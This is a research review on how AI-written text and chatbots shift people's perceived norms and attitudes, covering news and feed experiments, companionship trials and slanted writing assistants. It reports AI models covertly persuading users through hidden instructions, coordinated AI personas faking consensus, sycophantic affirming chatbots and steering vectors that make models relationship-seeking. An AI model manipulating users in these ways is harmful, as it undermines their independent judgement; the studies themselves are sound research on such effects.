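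The readers judged individual writers, and no one asked them to estimate public opinion. If a third of the posts in the office worker's feed had this kind of help, and she read them as these readers did, the average post would seem about 1.5 points more extreme. If AI made supporters and opponents of rent control sound equally firm, she could still judge correctly which side had more support while believing that hardly anyone was undecided. Researchers would miss this drift in perceived polarisation if they asked people only to estimate what percentage of the public supports the policy.

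The distortion was difficult to prevent. Warning writers did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI text, and instructing the model to preserve their position did not significantly reduce the distortion. Röttger and colleagues cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4 by generating several drafts and selecting the one that a trained model predicted would be closest to the writer's own stance. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version also fell, from 59% to 49%, which gives a company that wants people to like its writing assistant a reason not to use this method.

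The distortion may also affect readers' attitudes. In another study of 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed little. But AI changed the impression most when the original was weak, so part of this difference may reflect poor human paragraphs rather than distortion.

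Researchers warned in *Science* in 2026 that someone could also fake a consensus deliberately, using coordinated AI personas that pose as many independent people. In the open-space experiment by Weaver and colleagues, three comments under three names raised estimates of public support by 15.3 points, compared with 9.1 for three comments under one name. As a rough guide, this suggests that a single account that keeps posting could achieve a good part, but not all, of the effect of several invented people.

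Real feeds are less favourable to such an operation. The students read three comments that all agreed, and they believed the comments were randomly selected from a representative group. The office worker would see the personas' posts among other people's, including some that disagree, and she may not regard strangers online as typical of her city. She may also have some idea of where her neighbours stand. Fake consensus should therefore work best on new or local questions, where people have little other evidence of what others think. An experiment could test this by varying the share of personas in a realistic feed and asking people several days later how much support they think a proposal has.

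### Questions that separate norms from personal views

Many surveys use the word "norm" for questions about what respondents themselves accept, as in Google DeepMind's study of AI friendship. To tell the two apart, researchers need to ask about other people's behaviour, other people's approval and the respondent's own view separately. Suitable questions might look like this:

| What it measures | AI companionship | AI-written political posts |
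|---|---|---|
| Descriptive norm | Out of 100 adults in your country, how many have a chatbot as a friend or partner? | Out of 100 people who post about politics, how many let AI write some of their posts? |
| Injunctive norm | Out of 100 adults in your country, how many would say this is acceptable? | Out of 100 adults in your country, how many would say this is acceptable? |
| Personal acceptability | Do you find this acceptable yourself? (Yes or no) | Do you find this acceptable yourself? (Yes or no) |

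Questions about perceived support for a policy, like those in the open-space experiment, belong with the injunctive norms, since they concern what others favour.

Researchers can ask respondents to guess how many people out of 100 approve of something, then compare the guesses with actual approval. If 30% of a representative sample find AI companionship acceptable but the average guess is 50%, respondents overestimate approval by 20 points, and a later survey can show whether the gap has grown. A yes-or-no answer is too coarse to show small changes in a person's own view, so a study of drift should also ask respondents to rate their own approval from 0 to 100.

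The reference group has to be the same in every survey, because "people" might mean someone's friends in January and the whole country in June. Question order also matters, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their beliefs, and answering the personal question first could strengthen that tendency by bringing their own view to mind. Randomising the order, as Pillai and colleagues did with most of their ratings, keeps this from pushing everyone's answers in the same direction.

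## What have long experiments with news and social media found?

Experiments that change people's news or social media for weeks or months have mostly found small or undetectable shifts in attitudes. Studies comparing places that received different television programming for years suggest larger effects. News and social feeds are the closest precedent for AI-generated content because they also expose people to a large mix of material that they only partly pay attention to and that mostly isn't meant to persuade.

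### Changing people's news

Broockman and Kalla (2025) made the largest change to what people saw, in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, to watch its rival CNN for four weeks in September 2020. In an interview with Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they say they found heavy Fox viewers through data from internet-connected televisions, offered a random group $15 an hour, and used quizzes to check that these people had watched. The paid group answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

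*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes a study of 763 people who had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers paid 304 of them to watch CNN, and they watched an average of 5.8 hours of it a week. Afterwards, these 304 were 6 points more likely than the other 459 to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the US, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Their views on policing, race and climate change barely changed, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

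Much of this looks like learning. Broockman and Kalla argue that each channel leaves out news unflattering to its own side, so its viewers learn different facts. Viewers did not reject what CNN told them. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* likewise found almost no evidence that news from the other side pushes people further toward their own.

Two months later, most of the paid group had gone back to Fox and their opinions seemed to have gone back too, though Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. In the simple carry-over model, returning to Fox can't explain the change in opinions. Both groups were then watching much the same thing, so the difference between them should have shrunk only as fast as the effect of watching CNN faded. After two months, more than half of the difference would have remained with a daily carry-over of 99%, compared with about a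 twentieth at 95%. The fading therefore fits 95% better, unless Fox's coverage actively undid what the paid group had learned from CNN.

Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a much smaller change, closer to everyday exposure to AI, in *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021). During the 2018 midterm campaign, they asked a random third of 1,037 Americans to make Fox News their browser's homepage and another third to use HuffPost, a left-leaning site. The rest received neither request. They surveyed participants seven times between July 2018 and October 2019.

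In the first week, the HuffPost group spent about 50 seconds more a day on that site and the Fox group about two minutes more on theirs, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions* (2021). Two minutes a day adds up to about 14 minutes a week, and participants had previously spent less than 34 minutes a week on news sites. By the eighth week, the Fox group was still making 3.7 extra visits a day, but the HuffPost group only 0.4.

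After adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested, Guess and colleagues found little evidence that either site changed people's opinions or their feelings about politicians and parties. But both groups lost trust in the mainstream press, and the difference was detectable up to a year later.

This is the best sign of lasting drift in any of these experiments. It is a little odd, because with a daily carry-over of 99%, less than 3% of a shift would remain after a year. Perhaps changes in trust fade much more slowly than changes in other attitudes, or something kept pushing trust down. JungHwan Yang, one of the researchers, points out that people who stop believing the mainstream press look for other sources, which could sustain their distrust. The result could also be due to chance, since the study measured many outcomes and this was the main one to last.

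### Changing the feed

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to alter the feeds of consenting users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments, which involved 23,377 people. For three months, the treatment group saw less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of the treatment group's feed, compared with 53.7% of the control group's. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures.

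Two companion experiments also did not find an effect on attitudes. One removed reshared posts, as Andrew Guess explains in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. The other, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced the platforms' ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Users with this feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their attitudes stayed about the same.

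These results are consistent with feeds having small effects on politics, though they are often taken to mean that feeds have none. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or larger. Kalla's eight weeks of stealth persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, well below that limit.

Testing an algorithm by switching it off also has a problem. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could estimate the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

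Turning it on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Turning it off had almost no effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other).

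Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the algorithm showed people conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. Those accounts would stay in a user's feed after the algorithm was turned off. To check this, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in that feed than those who stayed on it. This is an example of the feedback loop described in the previous section, in which early exposure affects later exposure.

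Researchers randomised the feed people used during the study, but people had chosen the feed they started with. Those who had already left the algorithmic feed may differ from the others in ways that make them easier to influence. The result still held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits.

If following accounts preserves the effect, then leaving the platform should do more than changing the feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization, while quitting during the 2020 election seemed to reduce votes for Trump, though that result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. But quitting also removes news and friends' photographs, and it frees up time. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which pools a French experiment from 2022 with earlier ones, estimates that deactivating raises well-being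 by 0.05 SD. So a change in someone's politics after quitting might have little to do with the slant of what they used to read.

Feelings towards the other party can change quickly when researchers target certain kinds of posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science*), 1,256 people installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. The feeds were left unaltered for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

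People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the change didn't show up in the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

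The effects were not proportional to the change in exposure. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by 23% in the other. Participants normally saw about 17 such posts a day, so removing about fifteen had roughly as large an effect as adding four. Both estimates are imprecise, which may fully explain the mismatch, but each added post might also have more effect than each removed one because people notice added posts.

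Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts or grows. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a newer, much longer trial, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, replaced political posts or added reliable news.

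Averaged over the five alternative feeds, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The feeds had no detectable effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for political violence. With ten planned outcomes, a single result at the 5% level could be due to chance. All five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, but they shared one control group, so this is weaker evidence than five separate trials would provide.

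*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that provides better support. Levy prompted Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing political side, and Stray and colleagues estimate that this reduced polarization by about 0.03 SD. The two studies used different methods and found almost the same small effect.

### Channel numbers as a natural experiment

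The best-known evidence of larger effects over years comes from differences in Fox News's channel number across the United States. Cable companies number their channels differently from place to place, and Fox News, which launched in 1996, was often given whatever number was free. People flicking through channels are more likely to stop at a low number, so Fox gets slightly more viewers where its number is low. If the number has nothing to do with local politics, it works like a lottery that gives some places a little more Fox than others, year after year.

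Martin and Yurukoglu used this lottery in *Bias in Cable News* (2017). In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect per minute = difference in Republican vote share ÷ difference in minutes of Fox watched

where both differences are between places with low and high channel numbers. They estimated that 2.5 extra minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers whom the channel number had led to watch more.

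Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox's channel numbers were unrelated to the local characteristics that predict viewing and voting, which is evidence against the concern that cable companies gave Fox a low channel number where they expected conservative customers. They also found that satellite customers, who don't use the cable company's numbers, didn't watch more Fox in towns where its cable number was low. If those towns simply liked Fox more, their satellite customers should have watched more of it too.

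Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how viewers choose channels and how those choices change their politics. They estimated that without Fox, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000, 3.6 points lower in 2004 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because more people were watching and the channel became more conservative.

This is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which 5.8 hours of CNN a week changed nobody's vote, but how hard depends on how exposure adds up. Four weeks at that rate is 23 hours of television, which would take almost eleven years to accumulate at 2.5 minutes a week. If only total hours matter, the two results are consistent, because an experiment with 763 people is too small to detect a shift of 0.3 points.

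If the effect depends on the weekly rate of exposure, the results disagree badly. Scaling up from 2.5 minutes to 5.8 hours gives a shift of about 42 points. Even with a daily carry-over of 99%, four weeks should have produced about a quarter of that, or ten points, but Broockman and Kalla found no effect on votes.

### Why the estimates differ

The experiments may have been too short. In that case, longer ones should tend to find larger effects, but so far they haven't:

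| Change in exposure | Time before last survey during or just after it | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts on X cut by 91% | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| CNN for 5.8 hours a week | 4 weeks | 3 degrees colder towards Trump |
| X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Like-minded Facebook content cut by a third | 3 months | None detected; 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
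| Five altered feeds on three platforms | About 4 months | 0.027 SD less polarized |

These studies changed different things, so the table can't show that effects fail to accumulate. The carry-over model is a better guide to how much a short study would miss. By the final survey in the trial by Stray and colleagues, most people had spent three or four months with altered feeds. Even with a daily carry-over of 99%, an effect would reach about two thirds of its ceiling in that time, so the trial's short length alone could hide a large effect only if carry-over were higher. At 99.9%, about a tenth of the eventual shift would have appeared by then. The loss of trust in the press that lasted a year is the only experimental result that suggests carry-over might sometimes be that high.

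There is more evidence that the experiments changed exposure too little. Politics makes up about 7% of what a typical Facebook user sees, and a little over half of that comes from like-minded sources. Cutting like-minded political content by a third therefore removes roughly one post in eighty. The browser experiment added a minute or two a day, and Stray and colleagues couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most scrolling happens. If someone did a fifth of her scrolling on a computer, and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, changing her feed on every device would reduce polarization by about 0.14 SD instead of 0.027. No one has tested whether the effect grows that way. The CNN experiment changed exposure far more and produced clearer effects, but mainly on beliefs about recent events.

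Control groups may also have absorbed much of the influence, either before the experiment (the pretreatment problem) or from other people during it. Three quarters of the users in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were already on X's algorithmic feed, and changing the feed had no effect on them. Stray and colleagues expect a change to everyone's feed to have a larger effect than their trial did, partly because politicians and others would adapt their posts to the new ranking. A study of channel numbers captures some of these indirect effects because it compares whole towns. It misses any nationwide effects of Fox, such as changes in which candidates Republicans chose, because those reached towns with high and low channel numbers alike.

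The studies also concern different people. Broockman and Kalla recruited devoted viewers, most of whom had probably decided how they would vote long before September. People whose viewing depends on a channel number are casual viewers who might as easily have watched something else, and a few minutes of viewing could matter more to them. This difference seems too obvious to ignore when comparing the two estimates, and it would remain even if both were exactly right.

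Finally, the observational estimates may be too high. A slight connection between channel numbers and local politics could produce an effect as small as 0.3 points, and the checks on demographics and satellite viewing can't exclude every such connection. The 6.3-point estimate for 2008 is less certain, because it rests on a model that extrapolates from people swayed by a channel number to Fox's entire audience. Other observational work has found less. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites a panel study from 2016 in which Facebook use had no clear relation to false political beliefs. For drift from AI, the 0.3-point estimate is the more useful precedent, because it comes from a small difference in exposure that lasted for years and that hardly any viewer would have noticed.

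## How do people's views change over weeks of using a chatbot?

In experiments lasting from five days to eight weeks, people's political views have hardly changed, while their views of AI have changed more. The difference may be due more to how much exposure people get than to anything particular to politics, since they encounter a chatbot's manner in every conversation but its arguments about a policy only when that policy comes up.

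### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In the most direct test of political drift from AI, a field experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that made hidden arguments about an economic policy, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the openly persuasive conversation.

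The estimated effect of 0.034 is too small for a study of this size to measure precisely. If the groups were equal in size and people's first ratings correlated at 0.7 with their last ones, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.03 to 0.10. So the true effect could be zero or almost three times the estimate. Even at the top of that range, eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have shifted views only about a quarter as much as one open conversation.

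Very different patterns of exposure can produce nearly the same small average shift. Suppose 97% of an effect carries over each day, which is roughly what *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* implies if the effects it measured faded steadily over the month. If one participant in five had a single conversation as persuasive as the open one, at a random point in the eight weeks, the average shift at the end would be about 0.035 SD. Daily pushes of just over 0.001 SD for everyone would produce nearly the same average. In the first case, most people would never have been exposed, and someone who talks about economic policy every day might be affected far more than the average suggests.

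If everyone did receive a small daily push, the carry-over model gives a rough idea of what longer use would do:

| Daily carry-over | After eight weeks | After a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 97% | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 99% | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| 99.9% | 0.034 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

A year of hidden persuasion would therefore shift attitudes by less than 0.1 SD unless the effects were close to permanent. If the true eight-week effect were at the top of the interval, every figure would be almost three times as large, and the 99% row would reach about 0.2 SD after a year. A shift of that size would be worth knowing about in an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Still, the experiment makes large political drift on a single policy look unlikely, at least from a chatbot that discusses the policy only when the topic comes up.

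It is less informative about an assistant that leans the same way on everything. Suppose the office worker's assistant moved her views by 0.034 SD on each of 20 policies, and that people's answers on any two of those policies correlate at 0.3. Her average across all 20 would then shift by about 0.06 SD, because averages vary less between people than single answers do. That shift would be easier to detect than the shift on a single policy, but it is still small.

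Kalla's chatbot also argued against whatever each person already thought. A slanted assistant would push everyone the same way, so some users would hear arguments for views they already held. If the asymmetry in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also holds for repeated exposure, a slanted assistant would mostly affect people who disagree with its slant, perhaps making them less sure rather than changing their minds. Perceived norms could also have changed more than attitudes did.

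### Weekly debates and moral judgements

People's views may not change much even when a chatbot is made to stay on the topic. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and model throughout, and the model had hidden instructions never to let the user change the subject. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they still held their initial position and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

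In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report that participants tended to stay anchored to their first opinions despite hearing the AI's arguments again each week, a pattern they call "longitudinal inertia". Participants who reported more change tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to get more enjoyment from thinking.

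This is weak evidence that repeated persuasion fails, because the models were not told to persuade users of anything in particular. They were told to point out fallacies in the user's first message and then keep replies to about 100 words. The website also prompted participants to question the AI's certainty and argue back. The study had no group without AI, and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered remained in the final data. Participants who found the debates irritating or were losing interest in the subject had three chances to drop out.

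The link with trust is also hard to interpret. People who trust AI may be easier to influence, or they may just be more willing to credit it when asked whether it changed their minds. A pattern in self-reports is not enough to support the title's claim that AI can persuade *only* people who trust it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on moral judgement that found larger changes, which lasted two weeks. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, arguing for leniency if it was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. For four other acts, they had neutral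 conversations with another chatbot.

Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, ratings of the acts on which the chatbot had argued for leniency fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it, and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Relative to the neutral conversations, the effect was about 0.47 points both times, so it persisted but did not grow. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as having strengthened over the two weeks, but the further drop of 0.17 points was not statistically significant, and ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations fell by the same amount.

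Some of that persistence may come from the procedure. People rated the same eight acts three times, so at the follow-up they may have remembered their previous answers and tried to be consistent. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, a natural tendency for extreme ratings to become milder would also look like persuasion. The neutral acts only partly control for this, because their ratings were less extreme to begin with. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but with so few people a small distortion would be hard to exclude.

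Judgements about punishment moved less consistently, so a participant could come to see favouritism as less wrong and still want the same punishment for the manager. Each act came up in only one conversation, so the experiment provides some evidence about carry-over, but none about whether more conversations about the same act would have added to the effect.

### Steering a model in graded doses

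To find out how an effect depends on dose, researchers need to vary the dose and keep everything else the same. In the companionship trial, Kirk and colleagues did this by changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers used nearly 16,000 training examples that paired a warm, relationship-seeking reply with a cool, formal one. From these they learned a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes the warm reply more likely when added at one layer and less likely when subtracted. In use, the calculation is

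steered state = original state + λ × steering vector

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, at 1 it is very eager for a relationship and at −1 it is cold and businesslike. The trial used five doses, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, with about 400 people on each.

Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but the warmth is harder to adjust by degrees and easier for users to undo. When simulated users asked the model partway through a conversation to change its style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. This matters in a trial lasting weeks because participants who dislike the chatbot's manner have many chances to ask it to change.

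People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a moderate dose of 0.5. The strongest dose, 1, seemed to put some of them off. A study that compared only the two extremes would therefore have underestimated how attached people can become. Belief that AI is actually conscious, however, rose steadily with the dose.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more likely to agree with users. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at a dose of 1.5, so some of the apparent effect of warmth could be due to sycophancy.

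Studies can also vary the degree of political slant, though more coarsely. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared people who had no conversation, people who got a model's ordinary informational answers, and people whose model argued openly for a side. Open advocacy changed people's views, but ordinary answers had no detectable effect, and the interval excluded the smallest effect of interest. The study did not test repeated exposure, so it does not show whether an effect too small to matter once could matter after a few hundred repetitions.

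### Views of AI and of other people

After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking model saw their chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool than people who had used relationship-avoiding versions, by 14.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seemed in conversation. The effect on whether they believed AI really is conscious was smaller, at 4.9 points. Kirk and colleagues measured that belief by combining five questions, such as whether AI can feel emotions and whether insults upset it. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious.

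Chatbots can also change how people feel about one another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and others used no chatbot.

People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the affirming group than in the neutral group, a difference of 0.19 SD. The affirming group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

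Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that users began comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but in the affirming group the gap was only 0.13. The office worker might find her sister's reaction to a problem a little disappointing, even though her sister reacted as she always does. Another possibility is that an agreeable chatbot encourages users to blame the people they complain about, but a separate experiment with 1,099 people found no sign of this after one conversation.

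The topic of conversation also seems to matter. In a study run with OpenAI, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned some people personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest choose their own. People's preferences for whom to talk to about personal issues shifted away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

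Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments with single five-minute conversations, in which the apparent effect of AI depended heavily on what it was compared with. Afterwards, 70% of people who had talked to an AI chose AI for sharing a future emotional experience, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human stranger. Most of this difference arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to talk to strangers. The share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 46% in that group, while it rose from about 68% to 70% among people who talked to an AI.

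In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice, participants' views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it personalised its answers. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 SD between versions of the chatbot. That is a reasonable target for a product feature, but it is almost nine times the political effect Kalla found, so a trial this size would probably miss slow drift caused by one version and not another.

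### Do these effects build up?

Four weeks of conversations with a chatbot raised people's belief in AI consciousness, while a single conversation in another study had no detectable effect. The difference may come from accumulation, but it could also come from timing, because people in the month-long study answered right after their final conversation and people in the other study answered about a month after their only one.

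Fading alone could account for much of the difference. If 95% of an effect carries over each day, about a fifth remains after 30 days. The 0.88 points found in the single-conversation study could then be what remains of an immediate effect of about 4 points, close to the 4.9 points found after a month of use. If so, the later conversations mostly sustained the effect. A better test would randomly assign people to different numbers of conversations and survey everyone the same number of days after their last one.

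Weekly measures show change more directly, and several levelled off early. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people formed a sense of the chatbot as a friend or a tool within the first week, and that sense then stayed about the same. The shift in advice-seeking that Ibrahim and colleagues found also appeared early and persisted.

An early plateau has two possible explanations. One is that the effect of each conversation fades quickly, so the total soon stops growing. For the total to reach 90% of its ceiling in a week, about 72% of the effect would have to carry over from each day to the next, and the effect would halve within about two days of the last conversation. The other is that people form an opinion of the chatbot in the first few conversations and have little reason to revise it, in which case the opinion could last for years. Both would look the same during the trial, but questioning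 people a month after they stop using the chatbot would tell them apart.

Some effects grew over time. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics, and those who discussed emotional topics became increasingly comfortable sharing personal information. Between the first and fourth weeks, the difference between the groups rose from 4.2 to 9.3 points on this measure, and from 7.2 to 10.1 on how much they relied on the AI. This is the clearest evidence of accumulation in these trials, although practice at talking about feelings might explain part of it.

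Sadness about conversations ending also increased, but mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood by a chatbot over three weeks, while Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood over four. The trials used different models, topics and schedules, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

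These trials also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so they would not capture any tendency for people to use a chatbot more as they come to like it. Such a tendency is plausible, because when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the affirming one.

### Why might views of AI move more than political views?

One possible reason is that people have weaker opinions about AI. The office worker has probably heard arguments about rents for years, and her view may be tied to her party, her friends and her own lease. She may never have considered whether a chatbot can feel insulted, so a few conversations could make up much of what she bases her opinion on.

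A user can see for herself whether a chatbot is patient and remembers a problem she mentioned earlier in the conversation, but she has to trust it or look up the answer when it tells her that rent caps reduce building. Some of the change in people's views of AI is therefore learning from direct experience, especially about whether it is useful. This doesn't apply to views about whether AI is conscious. Kirk and colleagues made the model claim to have feelings by adding numbers to one of its layers, so its claims were poor evidence about whether AI has any.

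Neither reason explains why one open conversation in Kalla's experiment moved political attitudes by 0.36 SD, more than three weeks of affirmation changed advice-seeking or social satisfaction. People's views on economic policy could evidently change, at least in the short term, so a difference in dose is the more convincing explanation. Participants in the companionship trial spent between 100 and 200 minutes with a chatbot and were exposed to its manner throughout, whereas hidden arguments about one policy may have taken up only a small part of eight weeks' use.

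The companionship trial also compared a model made more relationship-seeking, at an average dose of 0.75, with one made less so, at an average of −0.75. By the researchers' estimate, the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as theirs at a dose of 0.28. Belief in AI consciousness rose roughly in line with the dose, so moving from 0 to 0.28 would raise it by about 0.9 points, compared with the 4.9-point difference between the two groups. If the SD of that belief is around 25 points, which is only a guess, the increase is 0.04 SD, about the same as the political effect. Much of the apparent gap between the two kinds of attitude could disappear if researchers compared equally realistic doses.

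Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Someone who has talked to an unusually affectionate chatbot for a month, and is asked every Friday whether it is more like a tool or a friend, can probably work out what the study is about. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the affectionate version makes the study's purpose easier to guess than the cold one does. Participants in Kalla's experiment were less likely to guess its purpose because the persuasion was hidden.

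Such guesswork can't explain everything. People did not rate the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful, which they might have done if they were just trying to please. But the behavioural evidence is weaker than the evidence from ratings. At the end of the companionship trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest for a moderately relationship-seeking model, but the average rate did not differ detectably between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

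## Do slanted writing suggestions and answers shift users' views?

An AI tool can shift people's views while helping them finish a paragraph or look up a topic, and most of them don't notice. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the chatbot could argue about a policy only when that policy came up. A writing assistant or search summary can favour one side through the words and facts it offers, without arguing. Experiments have found clear effects of this kind, but nearly all lasted one session and used a deliberately strong slant.

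### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favour social media for half of them and criticise it for the other half.

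People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both differences from the unaided group were about 0.5 SD. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. This was a shift of 0.22 SD, and the critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 SD in the other direction. The suggestions changed what people wrote more than twice as much as they changed the opinions people later reported.

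Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the slant was strongest in the posts that people wrote fastest. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting a suggestion, and posts that took four to six minutes still leaned towards the assistant's side.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by the same group, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, suggestions that favoured standardised testing moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is about 0.4 SD if the SD was a little over one point, which is a guess. The second covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured people's opinions weeks earlier, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done, and found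 that people given slanted suggestions moved towards the slant while the control group did not move.

In the first of these experiments, about 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with. In the 2023 experiment, though, the people who accepted less were mostly those who disagreed with the assistant. If the same was true in this experiment, the initial difference would have made the shift harder to find.

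### How a suggestion might change someone's mind

The simplest explanation is that suggestions give people ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, showing each a replay of their session. Many said that when they paused to think, a finished sentence appeared, and they started to ask whether they agreed with it before they had worked out what they thought. Suggestions were easy to agree with, and one person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical ones because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so it still determined what they wrote about.

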